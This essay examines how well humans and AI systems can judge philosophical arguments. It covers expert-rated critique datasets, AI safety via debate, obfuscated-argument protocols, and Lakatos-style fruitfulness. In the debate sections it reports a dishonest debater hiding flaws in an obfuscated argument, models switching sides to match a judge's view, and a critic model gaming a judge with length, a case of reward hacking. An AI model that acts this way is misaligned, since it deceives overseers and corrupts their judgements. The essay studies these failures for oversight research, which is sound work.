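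Any ladder of this kind stops where systems can no longer recognise work better than their own. Suppose philosophical ability could be measured on a scale, and a system of ability c could reliably recognise work up to level 10 + 0.9c (the numbers are invented). If the first system is at 50, the next generation could reach 55, and the two after that 59.5 and about 63.6. The gains keep shrinking, and the ladder never gets past 100, the level at which 10 + 0.9c equals c.

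Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that there may be such a point, but would find it a bit surprising if the pattern abruptly stopped. In the example, though, the pattern fades gradually. It would also be hard to notice that it had stopped, because graders that could no longer recognise better philosophy would still give some systems higher marks than others, and developers would still build the next generation from the systems with the highest marks.

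The Parfit example is also less encouraging than it looks, because readers today know his reputation and decades of replies to his work, so they are not relying on their own judgement alone. The ladder requires graders to judge new work without this help. They must also rank two systems that are both better than they are, which is harder than recognising that someone is good. A chess beginner can tell that two grandmasters are stronger than she is, but may not know which of them played the better move.

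The graders would grade reasoning rather than conclusions, so the ideal Kantian might be exactly as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, as Bentham's Bulldog admits. The ladder could then produce excellent versions of both without ever showing which is right.

### Bad philosophy and bad hands

The humans on the first rung may already be unable to recognise bad philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai compares AI philosophy to the hands in AI-generated images at the time, which often had four or six fingers. Developers had a good chance of fixing the hands because anyone could see when one was wrong, and more photographs of hands were easy to get. Nobody can produce good philosophy on demand, and it is much harder to tell whether an AI system's philosophy has improved.

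A commenter objected that people would easily notice if AI systems were philosophically incompetent and would not hand power to them, just as they would not employ AI mathematicians that were bad at mathematics. In reply, Dai worried that developers will optimise AI systems for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive arguments. The comparison also holds only if people can detect incompetence as easily in philosophy as in mathematics, which is the point in dispute.

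Another commenter suggested that the generators' landscapes might have been as bad as their hands, and that people are less sensitive to mistakes in landscapes. If so, people caught the bad hands only because human perception happens to be good enough at judging hands. An essay could have an equally bad mistake in a place where few readers would look.

Hands are also an example of production overtaking checking. Image generators later became much better at drawing them. But when Dai showed a picture with eight fingers to four leading language models of early 2025, three counted ten and the other counted twelve. In a comment on Carlsmith's later essay, Dai warned that AI systems might look philosophically competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. He added that much of human philosophy must be wrong too, because philosophers disagree so much.

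### A dataset of rated arguments

How well people can judge philosophical arguments is partly an empirical question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (dated September 2025, posted July 2026), contains 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and 951 critiques of them. People with expertise in these subjects rated each critique.

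One approach starts from the idea that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially in context. Few people can show whether utilitarianism is true. But if Alice defends it and Bob objects that it gives strange results when there are infinitely many people to benefit, both can see that he has raised a real problem. They can also see that the objection would be nearly irrelevant if Alice had said she was considering only finite cases.

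The experts used seven scales from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position would be damaged if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Suppose an author gives X and Y each an independent 50% chance of being true and argues that Z follows from either. Z then has a 75% chance. Refuting X would reduce this by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about one-third. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. The other scales are correctness, clarity, dead weight (irrelevant material), whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and overall quality. Appeals to authority don't count, so a critique of dualism that only mentions how many philosophers reject it gets 0 for strength.

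One position in the dataset is an attempt to refute the view, usually credited to David Hume, that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises are meant to be purely descriptive, one about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the other about whether her beliefs are true. The first premise contains an "ought", which invites an obvious objection, but the word appears only in the belief being reported. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept the premise, just as an astronomer can accept that some people believe the Earth is flat.

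A subtler critique is that the argument works only if its second premise implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, that person ought to do it. On this critique, the "ought" enters through that premise. Three experts rated both critiques, and Cooper and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rate the obvious one.

| Critique | Rated by | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
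|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Three experts | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.05 |
| Obvious | Claude Opus 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Subtler | Three experts | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Claude noted that the first premise describes a belief. This is why the critique fails, but Claude then decided that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim anyway and called the critique devastating. Avoiding this mistake required no knowledge of the wider debate. Claude may have accepted the critique because it resembles a standard objection to such arguments that is often correct.

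The experts are clearly right about the obvious critique, but their near-perfect marks for the subtler one seem too high. If Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs, the second premise would have no moral consequences. A defender could therefore say that the premise is descriptive and becomes relevant to Bertie only when combined with a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Whether such a premise counts as moral depends on where one draws the line between "is" and "ought", and philosophers could reasonably draw it in different places.

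### How far the experts agreed

To measure agreement, four experts rated the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours in meetings, and further in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only because of a specific point about the argument. The difference in overall scores made up half of the error measure, and differences on the other scales made up the rest. An error of 0 meant identical ratings.

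Before the discussion, each expert's ratings were on average between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the group's final average, and afterwards between 0.058 and 0.069. Some of the early error was probably carelessness, since Cooper's average distance fell from 0.123 to 0.077 when she rechecked her ratings before the discussion. She could consult AI ratings while rechecking, but thought they had helped little.

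On most critiques where two raters had differed widely, their final ratings were within 0.3 of each other. Three large disagreements remained, including one in which the raters still found each other's interpretations of the text implausible.

Another critique concerned the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others reduces freedom. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removes her legs at birth. Under the claim, only the second person is unfree to walk, which is presented as an odd result. The experts' overall ratings of the critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, partly because they differed on how compelling the comparison was.

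The last critique was of a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving people. It objects that people have a right to choose where they live. The experts' ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have considered this objection. A rater who thinks so learns little from the critique, even if she agrees with it.

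These 52 critiques are not enough to compare experts with models fairly. GPT-5, the best model tested, had an error of 0.169, but the experts had an advantage because the final average included their own revised ratings. A better comparison uses Cooper's first ratings of a larger set as the standard:

| Expert | Critiques | Expert's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
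| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, though the margins of error overlap for Kastner. Stronger models generally did better, but letting them reason before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly with its "thinking" mode, while Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. Worked examples in the prompt encouraged more thorough reasoning and prevented some mistakes.

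All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between GPT-5 and the experts is a poor guide to current systems. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models now identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. Rating critiques is a different task, but the result makes it harder to assume that experts are still better at it. The research group Epoch AI tracks models' scores on a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings. Anthropic describes a broader index that combines such tests, including 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

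A model could score well on the original dataset by recognising the style of a critique, without understanding philosophy. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong. The human raters were not told who wrote each critique, but it was often obvious.

In one encouraging case, the experts largely agreed on how strong a critique was, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. Cooper and colleagues think their results as a whole fit the idea that people can rate arguments more reliably than conclusions, though they did not measure agreement on the conclusions for comparison. But in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs when judging which of two arguments for the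 same side was more likely to persuade a judge. Their task was harder in one respect, because a reader can find an argument weak and still expect it to persuade.

Cooper and colleagues had a detailed rubric and a lot of time, but they were a small group of like-minded people. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the other raters were her co-authors and two people they thank for helpful discussions. They may have agreed partly because they shared views about what makes an argument good. Philosophers who distrust thought experiments, for instance, might rate the comparison between the two people without legs much lower than any of these experts did.

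## Survival under criticism and debate

An older way to test arguments is to expose them to opponents, who can find flaws that a few like-minded raters all miss. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He also thought we should hear objections from people who believe them, because our own teachers will state them too weakly. In Karl Popper's account of science, a theory similarly earns credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it. He thought no observation could refute a philosophical theory, but people could still criticise it by asking whether it solves the problem that prompted it.

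### What survival is worth

Suppose that a share p of arguments is sound and that each critic finds a real flaw in a flawed argument with probability d. The critics work independently and never reject a sound argument. If k critics have attacked an argument and failed, the probability that it is sound is

P = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ᵏ).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 arguments are sound, and each critic independently detects 30% of the flawed ones. With five critics, about 17% of the 800 flawed arguments, or 134, go undetected. These survive along with the 200 sound arguments, so a surviving argument has about a 60% chance of being sound.

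Suppose that half of the flawed arguments have flaws no critic can see, perhaps because all the critics share a mistaken assumption. These 400 arguments always survive, along with about 67 of the other flawed ones, and the chance that a surviving argument is sound falls to about 30%. Adding more critics can remove only the 67, so the chance never exceeds one third. A hundred AI systems with correlated errors could all miss the same flaws in this way.

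Critics can also reject sound arguments by mistake. The last column of the table is for a case where critics find every kind of flaw equally easily, but each critic rejects a sound argument 20% of the time.

| Critics who found no flaw | All flaws visible | Half of flawed arguments have invisible flaws | Critics also make false objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 23% | 22% |
| 5 | 60% | 30% | 33% |
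| 20 | 99.7% | 33% | 78% |

An argument that satisfies twenty such fallible critics is probably sound, but they will have rejected about 99% of the other sound arguments.

Popper would have disliked this calculation, since he denied that surviving tests makes a theory more probable. But he also insisted that tests be severe, and d represents that severity here. If critics barely read an essay, d is close to zero and the number of critics makes little difference.

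### The verification principle and the ontological argument

Some refutations last, including that of the verification principle, which A. J. Ayer defended in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). The principle says that a statement is meaningful only if it is true or false by definition or if observations could count for or against it. Ayer used it to dismiss much of metaphysics and theology as meaningless. Critics argued that the principle is meaningless by its own standard, because it doesn't seem true by definition and no observation could confirm it.

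Defenders of the verification principle could reply that it is a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful". That avoids the contradiction, but a metaphysician can decline the proposal. The principle also proved hard to state. Ayer's original wording counted a statement as verifiable if, with the help of other premises, it implied an observation that those premises did not imply alone. But "the Absolute is lazy", together with "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", implies "this is white", and the same method makes any statement count as verifiable. Ayer revised the wording in 1946, but three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version still counted almost any statement as verifiable. Few philosophers defend the principle today.

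The ontological argument has had a different history. In about 1078 Anselm of Canterbury defined God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. He argued that even someone who denies that God exists understands this definition, so God exists at least in the mind. But if God existed only in the mind, we could think of something greater, the same being existing in reality. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

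Anselm's ontological argument holds that God, the greatest conceivable being, must exist because existing is greater than being merely imagined. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island, which suggests that the argument has a flaw but doesn't locate it. Immanuel Kant later placed the flaw in the assumption that existence is a property that can make a thing greater. In 1960 Norman Malcolm accepted Kant's point about existence but argued that *necessary* existence is such a property, and Alvin Plantinga then built a version on the premise that a maximally great being is possible. Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure the ontological argument is fallacious than to say exactly where the fallacy lies.

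The objection to Ayer relies mostly on the standard he set himself, so his defenders could not easily reject its premises. Kant's objection relies on a theory of existence that Anselm's defenders can dispute. The formula requires counting failed attacks, but philosophers disagree about whether Kant's failed. Nine centuries of objections are therefore weak evidence about whether Anselm was right.

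### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting a judge decide whether each attack succeeds. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win this zero-sum game. The judge knows less than the debaters, so the method depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

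Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one branch. If both debaters make their best moves, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

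Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer questions in the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution x for H to check, the two can answer questions in NP, which have the form "there is an x such that H(q, x)". A debate with one reply has the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y)", so Alice wins if she can make a statement that no reply defeats. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

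For example, Alice might claim to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. Bob thinks she is lying, so she has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one for her to split again. After about twenty halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

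In the 2018 experiment, a program that saw six randomly chosen pixels from an image of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to a false answer in advance. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%. Irving and colleagues admitted that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where people may refuse to give up a mistaken moral feeling.

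### Obfuscated arguments

The halving trick works only if Bob can tell which half contains the lie. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes trials with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't always tell which. If she could, she could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. A judge might find this argument suspicious, and Barnes and Christiano doubted that it would cause trouble in practice. They were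 more worried by physics questions, such as one about an iceberg, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied.

The method is to choose a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong, argue that it supports your answer, and repeat. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon contains several false claims among many true ones. Honest arguments for the physics answers also ran to dozens of steps, so a critic can't identify an obfuscated argument by its length. In the survival formula, obfuscation makes d tiny. If one step in a hundred is false and each critic checks a random step, five failed attacks raise the probability that the argument is sound only from 20% to 21%.

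Researchers have since designed protocols to deal with this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes one in which the honest side can win without much more computation than solving the problem takes, while the human checks only a small, fixed number of points. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge, and that argument may be impossibly long.

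*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, divides the argument into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then chooses a probability to challenge and has to say whether it is too high or too low. If the argument is obfuscated, the estimator can give low probabilities to many sub-claims, and the prover can't show that any particular one is unreasonable. Some correct arguments lose as well, because an honest prover is sure to win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

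Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove stronger guarantees for the same class of problems and use an example to show why stability matters. Suppose Alice argues that a claim is true because most papers on it are correct and support it, and she puts the share at two-thirds. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really do, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that an argument is too sensitive. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers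 questions.

Many philosophical arguments are as sensitive as the one with 50 papers. Anselm's conclusion depends on each of his premises, so these protocols would reject his argument even if it were sound. A philosopher could instead offer a stable case with many separate considerations, but then she has to show that they don't all rest on one intuition. Anselm's argument is also short enough for anyone to examine every step, so obfuscation isn't the main difficulty with it. All these protocols assume that a debate eventually reaches a question the judge can answer, but a debate about Anselm may end with the same question that started the disagreement, whether existence can make a thing greater.

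### Experiments with known answers

Most early experiments asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters had read. Short debates did not help the judges in 2022, but longer ones did in 2023. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports three suggested reasons for the difference. The 2023 debates were longer, the judges could not read any of the story, and they could ask questions. Results in 2024 were mixed when judges could see everything the debaters saw. These mixed results matter for philosophy because the reader of an essay usually has the whole argument in front of her.

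*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people without giving the debaters any secret information. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for instance that such aircraft had never existed. All participants chose between two specific claims, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or consulted a single AI adviser that argued for one claim, and then chose again.

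| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group started lower than the group with an adviser. Discussing the debate afterwards did not help groups of judges, whose accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence was more useful, since the most confident 28% of judgements after a debate were right 75% of the time.

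Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's points without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.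 If this held for philosophy, a reader would gain more from one good objection she can check than from a long exchange.

Debate may be most useful during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to its peak. But the critic's contributions had to be short. In trials without a word limit, it learned to write at length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticisms.

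Similar tricks work on people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence. These devices moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study included only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Speaking order also seemed to influence verdicts. Participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but a debate about free will has no such evidence.

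### Debate without known answers

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether debate's central claim holds outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements". Experiments since then have mostly not answered this, because measuring a judge's accuracy requires known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it tested contentious subjects, such as COVID-19, on which people had strong prior beliefs. It found that debate led them towards the truth more effectively than a single adviser did, but the claims were still factual.

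Debate may produce worse results in philosophy because observations constrain false claims less there. In the 2018 proposal, a debater who says that a picture of a cat shows a dog has to explain away the cat's green eye, perhaps as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green around it, because each lie has to fit facts that the debater did not choose. A false moral theory may not conflict with any observation, and its defender can reject any intuition that counts against it. However, the finding that experts could agree about the strength of an objection while disagreeing about its conclusion suggests that judges might at least judge individual exchanges correctly.

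In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried debate on subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views on 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 on which every model's answer was stable under rewording. The models then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their original view. The researchers treat this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if arguing against one's own view counts as a kind of lying.

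The evidence for that reading is weak. On a typical question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that its verdicts depended heavily on its own prior opinion. Language models tend to share opinions, so the debaters may have won with their own views because the judge already held them. Another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without being told which side the debater had originally favoured. It rated the arguments *against* the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. Nobody could check whether the judge's verdicts were right.

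The models also often switched sides to argue for the judge's view when they learned that it opposed their own, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. Mill wanted to hear objections from people who believed them and would defend them in earnest. A debater that picks its side to match the judge's view is a poor substitute. Assigning sides would prevent the switching but wouldn't make the debater more committed to its position.

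Researchers could still measure whether debate removes errors that can be detected without knowing the right answer. Irving and colleagues suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. The trolley and footbridge cases would suit this test, since philosophers' answers depend on which case they see first. If judges who had read a debate gave the same answers in either order, the debate would have removed a known error, whether or not it is right to divert the trolley.

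## Fruitfulness and research programmes

Critics and debaters test a theory by looking for faults in it. Another test is what the theory helps people do, such as solve problems they could not solve before. Theories and concepts that help in this way are fruitful, and Rudolf Carnap, Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos each gave a different account of fruitfulness.

### Fruitful concepts and theories

Carnap wanted philosophers to replace vague concepts with better ones, a process he called explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he required the new concept to be exact, simple, similar enough to the old one to do its job, and fruitful. By "fruitful" he meant useful for stating many general truths, either scientific laws or theorems. For example, people once counted whales as fish. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded whales because it let them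 state many more general truths about fish.

Carnap's work on confirmation is a more philosophical example. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that a few plausible assumptions about evidence imply that every statement confirms every other. In a simplified version of the argument, learning that a coin landed heads confirms the claim "the coin landed heads and the Moon is made of cheese", because it establishes the first half. That claim implies that the Moon is made of cheese, so the result of the coin toss confirms that too.

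Carnap separated two meanings of "confirms". Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H absolutely if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold, and incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). The coin toss confirms the combined claim incrementally because it doubles the claim's probability, though that probability is still tiny. But only absolute confirmation always carries over to a claim's consequences, since they are at least as probable as the claim itself. The argument about the Moon starts with the incremental meaning and then switches to the absolute one.

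Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, point out that Carnap's requirements of fruitfulness and similarity are in tension. A new concept gives new results only because it differs from the old one, so the more fruitful it is, the less similar it may be. P. F. Strawson had objected that Carnap's method changes the subject. Suppose an AI-written essay defines objective moral claims as those that all fully informed people would accept, and proves a dozen theorems about them. The theorems might be useful, but a reader still would not know whether cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

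Kuhn (1972), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five qualities by which to judge a whole theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful theory reveals new phenomena, or unnoticed relationships between known ones. Kuhn thought that scientists could reasonably disagree about how to apply and weigh these standards. Copernicus's moving Earth was inconsistent with the accepted explanation of how stones fall, which was a reason to prefer Ptolemy's system. Copernicus's system was simpler in that it needed only one circle per planet to explain the planets' general behaviour, while Ptolemy's needed two, but calculating a planet's exact position took about as much work in either system.

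### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos thought we should judge a series of theories instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that the theories in a research programme share a hard core of claims that its researchers refuse to give up. The researchers can change the further assumptions, which form a protective belt around the hard core. In Newton's programme, the hard core was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. These laws imply nothing about what anyone will see in the night sky without assumptions about the planets' positions and masses.

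When a prediction fails, something in the core or the belt must be false, and members of the programme blame the belt. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. Astronomers assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for an oddity in Mercury's orbit but never found the extra planet, and Einstein later explained the orbit with a different theory of gravity. Lakatos thought astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory until then.

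To stop this from excusing any amount of stubbornness, Lakatos distinguished progressive programmes from degenerating ones. In a progressive programme, each new theory predicts facts that no one would expect from its predecessors or rivals, and some of these predictions come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to correctly predict when a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its theories predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained this only afterwards.

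Laudan's account of progress counts solutions to old problems as well as new ones, so it does not require novelty. As Dellsén and colleagues explain, it also counts solutions to conceptual problems, which concern theories themselves and how they fit together. Philosophers work mostly on conceptual problems, so Laudan's measure is easier for them to use than Lakatos's. But because problems are defined within each tradition, solving one that rests on a mistake, such as how much phlogiston charcoal contains, also counts as progress. Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. A scientist can sensibly work on a theory because it is solving problems quickly, without yet believing it.

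### What could count as a novel prediction in philosophy

Novelty matters because an author can usually adjust a theory to fit what she already knows. Suppose a reader gives a philosophical theory a 20% chance of being right, and thinks it would have a 60% chance of solving some further problem if it were right and a 20% chance if it were wrong. If the theory solves the problem, its chance of being right rises to about 43%. But if its author built it to solve that problem, it would have solved it whether or not it was right, so the chance stays at 20%.

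The closest thing to a novel prediction in philosophy may therefore be a theory's solution to a problem that its author was not thinking about. Unexpected failures are informative for the same reason. Grundmann describes one that David Armstrong found in resemblance nominalism, the theory that only individual things exist and that they belong to the same type because they resemble each other. A red apple resembles a green apple more than a red car, so the theory has difficulty explaining why the red apple and the car are more alike in colour than the two apples are. Nobody had noticed this consequence before, so nobody had adjusted the theory to deal with it.

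The comparison with science is imperfect. Anyone with a telescope could see whether Halley's comet had returned, but philosophers have to judge whether a theory solves a problem, and they may disagree about that as much as they do about the theory itself.

Some of this difficulty goes away when people outside the dispute, such as engineers or linguists, adopt a philosophical idea, because they have their own standards of success and usually no stake in which philosopher wins. Unexpected links between areas can also be evidence, but analogies are easy to find because almost any two subjects have something in common. A link is stronger evidence when people can use it to prove something in one area that they had only known how to prove in the other.

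### Possible-worlds semantics

Possible-worlds semantics is probably the best example of a fruitful idea in recent philosophy. In the first half of the twentieth century, logicians had several rival systems for reasoning about necessity and possibility. Only some of these systems implied that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, and logicians had no agreed account of what this difference meant.

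Saul Kripke gave an influential one in papers published between 1959 and 1963, though others had similar ideas. His models contain a set of possible worlds and a relation R between them, where wRv means that world v is possible from the standpoint of world w. Writing □A for "necessarily A", he defined it as follows:

□A is true at w if and only if A is true at every v such that wRv.

If every world is possible from its own standpoint, then whatever is necessary is true (□A → A). If R is transitive, so that whenever v is possible from w and u from v, u is also possible from w, then whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary (□A → □□A). Logicians could now compare the rival systems by studying the properties of R.

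Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 used possible worlds to explain sentences such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit". Roughly, this sentence is true if the match lights in the worlds most like ours in which she strikes it. The account explains why adding a condition can make such a sentence false. "If she had soaked the match and then struck it, it would have lit" is false because the match doesn't light in the worlds most like ours in which she does both.

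Linguists found further uses. "You must pay your taxes" is about the law, while "she must be home by now" is about the evidence. From the 1970s Angelika Kratzer argued that "must" has the same basic meaning in both. It means that something is true in all the relevant worlds. The context determines whether those are the worlds where people obey the law or the ones that fit the evidence.

In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using a logic of this kind to check programs. He drew on work by the philosopher Arthur Prior, who had developed a logic of time partly to study arguments about fate. If the "worlds" are the successive states of a running program, □A can mean "A will be true from now on". An engineer can write a formula stating that two trains never have a green signal for the same stretch of track at the same time, and have a computer check whether the control system satisfies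 it. Hardware companies use such methods to look for faults in chip designs. Their engineers have no reason to care about the metaphysics of necessity and would stop using the logic if it didn't help them find faults.

Lewis argued in 1986 that this usefulness is a reason to believe in other possible worlds, as real as our own, just as the usefulness of sets gives mathematicians a reason to believe in sets. But an engineer's worlds are only states of a circuit, and Stalnaker used possible worlds while denying that they are other universes. People's success with a theory supports only the parts they rely on, and hardly anyone has relied on Lewis's universes.

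### The search for a fourth condition on knowledge

After Gettier showed that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, many epistemologists looked for a fourth condition to add. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem* compares his paper to a starting gun. In Lakatos's terms, the hard core was the assumption that knowledge consists of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* finds this assumption in the traditional definition. The protective belt was the fourth condition, which philosophers changed often.

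*The maturation of the Gettier problem* lists the main proposals. In 1963 Michael Clark suggested that knowledge cannot rest on a false premise, and in 1967 Alvin Goldman suggested that a person knows a fact only if that fact causes her belief in it. But in 1976 Goldman published a case that seems to be a counterexample to both. Henry is driving through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. The barn causes his belief that it is a barn, and he relies on no false premise, but many philosophers think he doesn't know it is a barn. Robert Nozick's 1981 proposal implies that he doesn't, because it requires that the person would not have held the belief had it been false, and Henry would have been fooled by a fake. The proposal also implies that someone can know she has hands without knowing that she isn't a handless brain in a vat, which most philosophers found hard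 to accept.

Work on the Gettier problem looks like a degenerating programme, because philosophers kept proposing new conditions for knowledge to handle the last counterexample and then meeting another. Some also began to study why the problem was so hard to solve, a question William Lycan called the "Gettier-problem problem".

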